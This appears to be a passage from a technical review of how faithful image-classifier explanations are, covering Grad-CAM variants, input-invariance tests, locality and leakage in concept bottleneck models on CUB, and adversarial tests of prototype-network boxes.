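B_v is feature map v, and the gradients are those of the class score with respect to its values. Suppose a feature map has two positions, upper and lower, both with the value 2. The class score rises by 1 for every unit at the upper position and does not depend on the lower one, so the gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by 0.5, which gives each position an importance of 1. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies each value by its own gradient and correctly gets 2 and 0.

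Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Its weights are random, except that those for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM importance at position (i, j) satisfies

E[GC_ij] ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

V is the number of filters, τ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the length of the vector of pixel values in the image patch at that position. It is zero only if the patch is completely black, so the bound is positive for every other patch, including those in the half that the network can't use.

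This describes an average over untrained networks. Random weights are as likely to make the sum inside the ReLU negative as positive, and the ReLU turns negative sums into zero. A positive average therefore doesn't mean that every heatmap highlights the unused half.

To find out what happens after training, the group made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same class with one of them in or near the unused strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on another. They then measured

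μ = 100 × ‖heatmap in the unused strip‖ / ‖whole heatmap‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. This is not the strip's percentage of the total importance. A completely uniform heatmap would score 49, because the strip covers 24% of the image and √0.24 is about 0.49.

| Heatmap method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
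| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods except HiResCAM give each feature map a single weight, and all of them highlight the strip to some extent. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap would. Ablation-CAM sets its weights by switching off whole feature maps and measuring the effect, which shows how much each map matters but not which positions in it matter.

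HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but this test doesn't penalise the opposite mistake, which is giving no credit to pixels that can affect the class score. HiResCAM's heatmap is zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is unused, so it leaves out the 37% in between.

### Why cutting connections avoids editing artefacts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't have to hide anything in the test images from the network, so no fill could mislead it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make the same argument for a test of their own. A painted-over patch can still influence the prediction through its shape and position, whereas pixels whose connections have a weight of zero can't affect it.

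The drawback is that the tester has to study an unusual network. The weighting error comes from Grad-CAM's formula, so it can also occur in ordinary networks, but it may be larger or smaller there.

In their DiFull test, Rao and colleagues arrange four photographs in a square and process each one separately, so that only the top-left photograph can affect the class score being explained. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class but cannot affect the score, so a heatmap should leave it blank. A heatmap that merely highlights everything typical of the class will highlight this photograph too.

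Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer as usual, marked both photographs. Layer-CAM, which doesn't average the gradients over positions, avoided this error. Gradient-based heatmaps, including integrated gradients, were almost perfect, and so was Occlusion, which covers one small square at a time. RISE did poorly because its random masks often leave an irrelevant pixel visible together with relevant ones, so it assigns some of the importance to the irrelevant pixel.

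Gradients automatically succeed on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Rao and colleagues also tested an ordinary network that processes the whole square together. There, the gradient methods spread positive importance almost regardless of which photograph showed the class, while Grad-CAM located the correct photograph well. But an ordinary network may use a similar-looking animal in another photograph, so this second test can't show that a highlight outside the correct photograph is wrong.

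### An object in the way

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) created the Photo Bombing dataset for *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* by covering parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs with irrelevant content and recording which pixels they had changed. They argue that a good explanation should not overlap with those pixels.

An explanation here is a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the predicted label when everything else has the background colour. Their method, CET, finds it by ranking regions by "responsibility":

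responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other regions that the tester must cover before covering this region changes the label. Covering those other regions alone must leave the label unchanged. If covering a cardinal's beak is enough to change the label, the beak's responsibility is 1. If the label changes only when the wing is covered too, the beak's responsibility is 1/2. The beak's responsibility is therefore above zero even when the wing can replace it, which a test that removes one part at a time would miss.

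More than 60% of CET's explanations avoided the occluder completely, almost 20% better than RISE, which came second. CET's explanations were also the smallest, which made them less likely to touch the occluder by chance. Size can't explain all the differences, though, because explanations from another method, DeepCover, were smaller than RISE's but overlapped more with the occluders.

The test assumes that the classifier doesn't use the occluder. BAM's accuracy checks support a similar assumption about its pasted objects, but an occluder, like a fill, can add evidence for a class. Since the original photographs are available, a tester could compare the class scores with and without the occluder and exclude the pairs where it raised the score.

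### Same output, different heatmap

A heatmap can also change when nothing has changed for the classifier. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits and made a second network that gives the same outputs for shifted inputs. They added the same vector m to every image and corrected for it in the first layer:

x₂ = x₁ + m and b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

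Here w is a neuron's weights and b is its bias. The shift adds wᵀm and the new bias subtracts it, so every later value in the network is unchanged, as are the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues therefore require the heatmap to be the same for both networks, a property they call input invariance.

In their first experiment, m was −1 for every pixel, so black changed from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0. For a single pixel with brightness 0.8, a first network with a weight of 2 and no bias computes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The second network receives the shifted value, −0.2, and has a bias of 2, so it computes 2 × (−0.2) + 2 = 1.6. Input × gradient gives the pixel an importance of 1.6 in the first network and −0.4 in the second.

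| Method | Same heatmap after the shift by −1? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Yes |
| Input × gradient | No |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

Bach's group developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the model. PatternAttribution is similar but estimates its reference point from the variation in the data, which cancels the shift. SmoothGrad's pass-or-fail result matched that of the method it averaged.

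The group also calculated a shift that would make a drawing of a cat appear in the heatmap of a chosen digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The network's output was the same as before, but the cat appeared in the heatmaps from input × gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with both reference images. It did not appear in the heatmap from PatternAttribution.

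The result for integrated gradients is less damaging than it looks. In the shifted encoding, zero means white instead of black, so the method was explaining the difference from a white image, which is a different question. The cat can also be kept out of the heatmap by adding m to the reference image, because the method multiplies by the difference between image and reference, and

(x + m) − (x₀ + m) = x − x₀

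A part-removal test should therefore specify the reference as an actual picture, such as a black image in the original encoding, not just as "zero". Input × gradient has no separate reference to adjust, so its dependence on the pixel encoding is harder to justify.

### Do the same regions move the score and the heatmap?

The tests so far rely on special images or networks. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), Tan proposed a test for ordinary classifiers, based on the idea that the regions that most influence the prediction should also most influence the heatmap.

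Tan divides an image into regions of about 50 pixels and hides random selections of them, 5,000 times per image. For every selection, the tester records the change in the predicted probability and recomputes the heatmap. Two sums then measure each region's influence:

S_prediction(k) = Σ (1 − |P − P_i|) × M_i(k)

S_heatmap(k) = Σ ρ(e, e_i) × M_i(k)

P and e are the original probability and heatmap, P_i and e_i are those for selection i, and M_i(k) is 1 if region k is still visible and 0 if it is hidden. The symbol ρ is Spearman's correlation. A region gets a high value if the prediction, or the heatmap, tends to stay close to the original when that region is visible. Sensitivity consistency is the rank correlation between the two lists:

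sensitivity consistency = ρ(S_prediction, S_heatmap)

A random heatmap should average zero. Most methods averaged above 0.6 on handwritten digits, but scores were much lower on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.609 on digits, scored −0.012 here, and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, so neither was clearly better than random. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, did best with 0.351. Results on photographs of traffic signs were similar, except that the plain gradient did worse.

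Tan also hid groups of the network's weights instead of image regions. Agreement was weaker even on handwritten digits, where integrated gradients had the highest average, 0.32. Agreement was stronger in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones.

A heatmap could score high on Tan's measure without responding correctly, because the measure records how much the heatmap's ranking of pixels changes. If the deer's head disappears from a photograph, the heatmap should stop highlighting the place where the head was, but moving the importance to the wrong place could count just as much as moving it to the right one.

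The masks may also affect the heatmap directly. Input × gradient assigns no importance to any pixel whose value is zero, however the network uses it. Tan set the masking rate at 80%, which makes the test images much less like ordinary photographs than an image of a bird with its beak removed would be. Tan acknowledges that this distribution shift may make the scores less reliable.

### Vision transformers

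Tan repeated the test on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the ranking changed. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients scored relatively well, while DeepLift was among the weaker methods. Twenty-one people who rated the heatmaps also preferred Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Tan takes this as a sign that the measure matches human intuition, but people can only judge whether a heatmap looks convincing, not whether it is faithful.

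*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) is less favourable to Grad-CAM. It recomputes heatmaps after randomising a network's weights or shuffling an image's pixels, changes so drastic that a faithful heatmap should look quite different. It reports low sensitivity for most methods on vision transformers, with Grad-CAM near zero on both ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. However, it measures change as the distance between heatmaps, which is small whenever their values are all tiny, so Grad-CAM's scores may reflect small values rather than a lack of sensitivity. A rank correlation would help to tell which.

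The two studies may also have used different methods under the name "Grad-CAM". A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so researchers have to choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review, found that researchers often don't specify which internal representation they used or how they combined the gradients. In attention-based versions, the heatmap may depend on the layer and on whether researchers averaged the layer's parallel attention heads before or after weighting them by the gradient.

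Heatmaps on transformers also score differently in tests of location. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) checks whether the highest point of a heatmap lies inside the box around the object. On ResNet-50, eight of 11 methods scored at least 0.92, while plain gradients and integrated gradients fell to between 0.58 and 0.67 on several kinds of transformer. But the boxes are large and central, so almost any compact heatmap centred on the image will score well. The test also doesn't establish that the classifier used the object, which is the purpose of BAM's accuracy checks.

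Setting the weights for a region to zero, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did, is not enough to stop a transformer from using that region. Attention passes information between all tokens, so by the last layer, where those weights would be zeroed, the tokens at the top of the image may already carry information from the bottom. Tomczyk and colleagues keep each part's contribution separate in their classifier by passing only that part's tokens through the network, along with a few general-purpose tokens that don't belong to any patch.

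They tested this separation by replacing a part in an image with the same part from a bird or other object of a different class. The evidence from that part then pointed to the new class in 57 to 80% of cases on detailed classification tasks, and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The contributions of the other parts changed by no more than 0.044. These part scores are built into the classifier, so the result doesn't carry over to heatmaps for ordinary transformers, but the same swap could be used to test those heatmaps.

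## Do concept scores fall when the part they name is removed?

In most concept models that researchers have tested on photographs, removing the named part barely lowers the concept's score, and removing a different part often lowers it about as much.

Unlike a heatmap, a concept score is part of the classifier's calculation. A concept bottleneck model often computes the class from concept scores with a single linear layer, whose weights a person can read. But it computes those scores from pixels with an ordinary deep network, so a score of 0.9 for "has a red wing" may depend little on the wing.

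This matters to anyone who wants to read the score as a description of the wing or to correct it. Users of these models can overwrite a wrong concept score, and the model then predicts the class again. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if the score for "curved beak" depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the image, the class predictor learns to use it as evidence about the species. When a person corrects the score by looking at the beak, the new score therefore has a different meaning from the one the predictor was trained on.

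A concept's score need not fall to zero when the part it names is removed. Someone who can't see a bird's wing can't rule out that it is red, so a sensible score might be close to the share of birds with red wings. The test doesn't apply to some concepts, such as overall size, because they don't belong to a single part.

### Species labels and image labels

Most of the evidence comes from CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present and how certain they were. The dataset also has keypoints for 15 parts and labels for whether each part is visible.

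Concept models usually train on a processed version with 112 of these attributes. This version gives every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a tail colour can be labelled "present" even when a branch hides the tail. Saralajew and colleagues found that these class-level labels agree with the workers' image-level labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose to 84% when they kept only the judgements that workers were certain of. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that was marked absent at the class level, for example because only a minority of the species has that plumage.

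A model that recognises the species can get every class-level label right without examining any part. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would match about 82% of the labels, but the two standard concept models in the study matched about 95%. Concept accuracy this high is a warning sign that a model may be inferring the labels from the species.

The species predictions support the same conclusion. The best classifier that received only the workers' image-level labels identified 37.5% of the test birds, while the two concept models trained on class-level labels identified 73% and 77%. The gap doesn't prove that the models' concept scores carry information unrelated to the concepts they name, because the workers made mistakes and a network can detect shades of colour that yes-or-no labels don't record.

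### Masking the right part and the wrong one

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region leave the concept score alone. They measure this in several ways, where g_j is the score for concept j:

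locality leakage = average over j of the largest |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ matches x inside the local region of j

locality intervention = average over j of the largest |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ is another image in the dataset with the same label for j

relevant masking = average over j of |g_j(x without the region of j) − g_j(x)|

irrelevant masking = average over j and k of |g_j(x without the region of k) − g_j(x)|, where the regions of j and k don't overlap

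Relevant masking should be high and the other three low. Relevant minus irrelevant masking is a specificity contrast made from absolute changes.

Raman and colleagues used synthetic images, COCO, and CUB. Each position in a synthetic image holds either a triangle or a square, and the concepts are "is a triangle" and "is a square" for each position. The researchers chose the shapes independently, so the shape at one position gives no information about the shape at another. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

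The comparison was between a plain concept bottleneck model and three newer designs. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector and passes the vectors to the class predictor. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. A label-free model uses no human concept labels and gets its concepts from large pretrained models.

| Images | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
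|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Plain bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Plain bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Plain bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
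| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The 0.500 in the first row is the most one could expect. Suppose a model is always right and gives the "is a square" concept a fixed score p when the position is blank. Masking changes the score by 1 − p where there was a square and by p where there was a triangle. If both shapes are equally common, the average change is ½(1 − p) + ½p = 0.5, whatever p is.

The highest possible relevant masking value is probably lower on CUB, because most concepts are absent from any given bird. The score for "white tail" should be near zero for a black-tailed bird and should stay there when the tail is masked. A relevant masking value of 0.113 is therefore not strong evidence of failure by itself, but masking an unrelated part changed the scores by almost as much, 0.107. COCO's objects are more distinct than a bird's parts, and the plain model did better on COCO.

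The CUB masks were black discs around each keypoint, with a radius of up to 30% of the image's width, trimmed to cover only pixels closer to that part than to any other. Filling them with the average colour instead of black gave the same pattern. For the tail concepts, Raman and colleagues also tried untrimmed discs of increasing size, and even large ones changed the confident scores little. They suspect that the models infer the tail's colour from the chest. A model may have to do this to match CUB's labels when the tail is out of sight.

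On the synthetic images, locality leakage disagrees with the masking results. The plain model's leakage was 1.000, the worst possible value, although masking other shapes hardly affected it. Raman and colleagues measure leakage by searching for the pixel changes that do the most damage. As with AIM's adversarial fill, this search may exploit regions the model doesn't normally use. They call concept embedding models and ProbCBM promising, partly because these had lower leakage, at 0.724 and 0.635. But both models responded almost equally to relevant and irrelevant masks on the same images, so lower leakage did not make their scores more specific.

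Locality intervention avoids unnatural images. Its value improved when the training data contained more combinations of concepts, falling to 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO with half of the available combinations. But no two red wings look quite alike, so the comparison image also differs inside the local region, and the measure includes some ordinary variation in the part itself.

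### When other concepts give the answer away

More varied training data may help because it breaks up correlations between concepts. Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about such correlations. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s clues among their values each point to a particular value of another concept, j. If every clue is right at least 1 − α of the time and occurs in at least a fraction β of the images, some predictor can infer j from the known concepts alone with

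error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With eight clues that are each 95% reliable and present in 30% of images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7⁸, or about 11%. The predictor does not need to use the part that j names.

The exponent s is valid only if the clues occur independently. Eight clues that always appear together are no better than one and would leave 70% of the images without any clue. The theorem shows only that a good shortcut exists, but training might not find it.

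With class-level labels, every image of a species has the same 112 concept labels, so a model can predict all of them without error from any part that identifies the species.

### Blurring parts of CUB birds

The blur test by Saralajew and colleagues, which uses two kinds of control mask, can show whether concept scores fall when the part they name is removed. Both of their models were trained on class-level labels.

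One model was a concept embedding model, and the other was a model that the researchers had constrained to keep species information out of its concept scores. The constrained model's network, BagNet-33, processes images only in patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and each concept score comes from the patch that best matches the concept. The model was trained on concept labels alone, without species labels.

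| | Constrained model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Image–concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |
| Possible scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall after blurring the named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Contrast with a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Contrast with an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted class changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The factor of 13 does not measure how much more responsive the constrained model is, because that model's scores have twice the range of the other's. The other model's scores are probabilities, so saturation can hide a response. The constrained model also received images cropped around the bird, while the other received whole photographs. The two tests used different networks and different image–concept pairs.

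Ratios within each model are safer to compare. Subtracting the contrast from the fall in score after blurring the named part gives the fall after blurring an unrelated part. This was 0.284 for the constrained model, or 65% of the fall for the named part, and 0.031 for the concept embedding model, or 91%. About a third of the constrained model's fall was therefore specific to the named part, compared with less than a tenth of the concept embedding model's.

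The concept embedding model's predicted class changed in 19.4% of cases even though its concept scores hardly moved. This is possible because its class predictor receives the concept vectors as well as the information in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the scores alone, it identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 75.0% for a linear classifier on the vectors and 76.9% for the full model. The concept scores alone therefore leave out some of what determined the prediction. However, the study does not report how often the class changed with the control masks, so some of the 19.4% may come from the blurring rather than the loss of the part.

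### The head as a stand-in

The constrained model's average combines very different results for different parts. Blurring parts of the head lowered the model's concept scores by 0.755 and changed the predicted class in 49.4% of cases, compared with 0.135 and 13.9% for other parts.

Each of this model's scores comes from one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could locate the evidence without a heatmap. They counted how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint on images 224 pixels wide. They then trained the same design on image-level labels and repeated the test.

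| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model's scores for body, wing and tail concepts depended mostly on the head. A bird's head is a good indicator of its species, which determines all these labels. Only the labels changed between the two columns, so they caused much of the bias towards the head. Restricting the network to small patches did not prevent this bias.

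Image-level labels did not fully solve the problem. Tails and legs remained hard to find, perhaps because they are small. In a stricter check, the patch had to be closer to the right part than to another part with a similar attribute, as when a bird has both a yellow wing and a yellow belly. The model trained on image-level labels passed in 56.9% of cases, compared with 51.9% for class-level labels and 50% by chance. The blur test covered only models trained on class-level labels, so it is unknown whether image-level labels also make the scores fall more when the named part is removed.

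Small patches reduced the species information in the concept scores. A linear classifier identified the species from these scores 72% of the time with ResNet-50 but only 43% of the time with BagNet-33. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Training BagNet-33 on species labels as well raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, because the species labels pushed the concept scores away from the concepts they were supposed to represent.

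### Training models to look in the right place

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier sign of the problem. A model gave an 86.4% probability that a bird in an image had a grey forehead. After the researchers removed the bird's whole head, the model still gave a probability of 82.7%.

Moving beyond single examples, they computed a heatmap for each concept on CUB, placed a 90-by-90-pixel box around its highest point and checked whether the annotated part lay inside. For the plain bottleneck model, the part was inside the box 12 to 26% of the time, depending on which of eight networks the model used. The three vision transformers scored lowest, at 12 to 14%. If the images were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the box covered 16% of the area, so the transformers did no better than a randomly placed box.

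The heatmaps could be causing this. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, which can highlight regions that a network doesn't use, and transformers also mix information between positions. Their result agrees with the masking and blurring tests but is weaker evidence.

Huang and colleagues blame the plain model's habit of averaging features over the whole image before it predicts concepts. Their replacement compares each position with a set of learned part prototypes and keeps only the best match for each prototype. Extra training terms keep the network's internal map aligned with the image and encourage concepts about different parts to use different places. This model located the part 42 to 71% of the time, with similar accuracy on species. But its locations came from its own prototype matches instead of Grad-CAM++, so the comparison changes both the model and the method of locating parts.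 A removal test gives more direct evidence of improvement. When they blacked out the relevant regions, the full model's concept accuracy fell much more than that of a version without the extra training terms.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, addressed the same problem for label-free models. For each concept that was present, they blacked out a box around the part and measured how much of the concept score remained. Two existing models kept 87% and 90% of the score on CUB, and 94% and 99% on a collection of animal photographs.

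Their own model, LCBM, gets guidance from CLIP, the model that scores how well images match phrases. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP compares each patch of the image with the description of every concept and picks out the best matches.
2. LCBM uses these matches to learn one prototype per concept, a vector meant to capture what the concept looks like.
3. During training, a penalty applies when the regions that influence a concept score differ from the regions that resemble its prototype.

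With the named part removed, LCBM kept 79% of the concept score on CUB, 88% on the animals and 66% on photographs of skin disease. The two older models kept 81% and 89% on the skin disease photographs, so the training helped, but most of the score remained. LCBM's accuracy on CUB species was 75.2%, between the older models' 73.2% and 76.5%.

LCBM also did better when Jeon and colleagues used Grad-CAM to check where the concepts were. That test favours LCBM, because its training penalty measures influence in nearly the same way as Grad-CAM. The deletion test is more independent, but it lacks a control mask, so some of the extra fall may occur with a black box anywhere in the image. LCBM also depends on CLIP to match patches with concepts, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP isn't designed to identify fine details.

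### Predictions about parts that aren't there

FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, allows a stricter test because every species has exactly one type of each part. About 41% of the training images lack at least one part. Concept models normally learn to predict a species' tail type for all of its images, including those without a tail.

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that checks a model's concept predictions against a table of species. The system issues a "certificate" for a species if it is the only one that fits the predicted parts, and otherwise abstains. In one example, a bird without a tail could belong to either of two species, but a standard concept bottleneck model predicted a tail type anyway and certified the wrong species.

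Ngo and colleagues compared this standard model with OCVE, which they designed. OCVE finds each part, crops it out and identifies it from the crop alone. If it can't find the part or its confidence is low, it reports the part as unseen. For the removal test, they chose birds whose visible parts were enough to identify the species, then greyed out a part so that the remaining parts fit more than one species. The correct response was then to abstain, but the standard model still certified a species in 60% of cases, compared with 2.3% for OCVE.

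The result was similar for birds that the renderer had drawn without some parts. Among familiar species, the remaining parts were enough to identify the bird in only 28% of these images. The standard model issued certificates for 54% of these images, and 45% of those certificates were wrong.

Some of this follows from the standard model's design. It has no output for "absent", so it can leave a part unnamed only when its confidence is low. The training labels also reward it for naming missing parts. But neither fact fully explains its errors on new species that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. On those species, 93% of its certificates were wrong, compared with 0.4% for OCVE. Ngo and colleagues retrained the standard model only on visible parts and used a separate detector to discard its predictions about missing ones. In that repeat of the experiment, the share of wrong certificates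 fell from 89% to 60%.

The remaining errors arise partly because the model infers one part from another. To measure this, Ngo and colleagues reversed the usual removal test. They removed part i and checked whether the prediction for a different part, j, changed:

λ = P(j predicted as the usual partner of i) − P(the same prediction when i is hidden)

The usual partner is the type of j that most often accompanied this type of i in training, and the test uses only birds with a different type of j. For example, if a certain beak usually came with a striped wing, λ measures how much showing that beak makes the model mistake another type of wing for a striped one. The average λ was 0.055 for the standard model, 0.048 for a concept embedding model and −0.004 for OCVE.

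A method with a small λ can still be unreliable. Separate networks, each trained to identify one visible part from the whole image, had a λ of at most 0.008, but 5.6% of their certificates were wrong, about ten times OCVE's rate. The reason is unclear.

Separate crops also help less with photographs. On CUB species absent from training, a version of OCVE with crops around predicted keypoints was right 63.1% of the time, but only 29.8% when Ngo and colleagues greyed out the head. The drop makes sense if the head carries much of the information about the species. In this version, one network predicts all 112 of the head's attributes, so it could still infer the colour of the throat from the crown.

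### Can leakage be useful?

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score or vector contains information beyond the concept itself. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i is the model's representation of it, Y is the class and I is mutual information. A representation of "red wing" has task leakage if it gives the class predictor more information about the species than the true answer to "is the wing red?" would.

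Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts is rarely complete, although most of the literature treats leakage as a defect. If a list for classifying animals omits scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will be poor at recognising reptiles. On CUB, bottleneck models that limit task leakage lose more accuracy when they have fewer concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. The proposed way to encourage benign leakage is to train the model to predict the right class when all its concepts have their true values.

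This is a good defence of extra information in the class prediction. CUB's concepts are incomplete, as the 37.5% accuracy from its image-level labels suggests, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that not every accuracy gain beyond that is a fault. If a concept embedding model's predicted class changes for reasons its concept scores don't show, the model may be using real visual evidence that no listed concept describes.

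But the defence doesn't cover a "red wing" score that stays high when the wing is gone. Raman and colleagues treat locality and leakage as separate problems, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a wing score is 0.83 for one species and 0.91 for another because their reds differ slightly. The score leaks information about the species, but all of it comes from the wing, so a removal test would find nothing wrong. Conversely, a model might predict a white tail from a white chest and output only yes or no. That score contains no more information than the true label would, but it comes from the wrong part. A connection that bypasses the concepts can reduce leakage by giving the extra information another route, but it did not improve locality in Raman and colleagues' synthetic tests, which is consistent with this distinction.

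*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that an unsuitable class predictor lowers accuracy and raises leakage scores, as an incomplete list of concepts does. High leakage alone therefore doesn't show that the list is incomplete.

A good response to corrections does not show that the concept scores depend on the right parts. When a user replaces all the scores with true values, the class predictor no longer receives the scores that the network computed from the image. A model could therefore respond perfectly to corrections and still compute its wing-colour score from the head when nobody corrects it.

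## Do prototype explanations depend on the image region they point to?

In most of the prototype models that researchers have tested, the match with a prototype comes partly from pixels outside the box that the model draws, although a user will naturally assume that it comes from those inside. If the box is around a bird's wing, for example, changing only the pixels outside it can lower the similarity to the prototype, move the box or change the predicted species.

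### From a grid of features to a box

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of numbers (features) at each.
2. The model compares the features at every position with each prototype, which is a list of the same length.
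3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity at the best-matching position.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get the class scores.

The similarity depends on the squared distance d² between the two lists:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If we ignore ε, these values correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

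ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest features from a training image of the same species, so that they can show it to the user as a patch of that image.

The 7-by-7 map of similarities is stretched to the size of the image, and the box is the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. The box therefore covers at least 5% of the image, an area of about 50 by 50 pixels, regardless of how much of the image influenced the match.

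Stretching the map assumes that each grid position describes only the matching part of the image, but Yan and colleagues point out that features at one location may encode information from elsewhere. The prototype's own patch has the same problem, because Chen and colleagues use the same method to find it in the training photograph. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Jones and colleagues (2024) argue that existing prototype models localise to the entire image, contrary to the boxes they display.

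*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) still draws boxes this way. It finds the grid position with the highest value for each prototype, rescales the coordinates to the image and calls the resulting patch the "exact evidence" for the prototype's contribution. This correctly identifies the grid position, but it doesn't establish which pixels produced the value there.

### Changing everything except the box

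An ordinary removal test would cover the box and check whether the similarity falls. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) instead leave the box intact and alter the rest of the image. The match should not change if it depends only on the box.

For each test image, they choose the prototype with the highest similarity and draw a box around the top 10% of pixels. This box is larger than ProtoPNet's own, which makes the test a little more lenient. An adversarial attack then changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each calculated to lower the prototype's similarity. Four scores compare the results before and after the attack:

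location change = 1 − average of |b ∩ b′| / |b ∪ b′|

activation change = average of (s − s′) / s

rank change = average of r′ − r

accuracy change = accuracy before − accuracy after

Here b is the box, s is the prototype's similarity, and r is the number of prototypes from other classes with a higher similarity. A prime marks the value after the attack. All four scores should be close to zero.

Suppose a box 70 pixels square slides 10 pixels sideways. The old and new boxes share 60 × 70 pixels and together cover 80 × 70, so the location change is 25%. If the similarity falls from 4 to 3, the activation change is also 25%.

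Sacha and colleagues tested four models on CUB, all built on the convolutional network ResNet-34. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and TesNet projects features onto the prototypes instead of measuring distances.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
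| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

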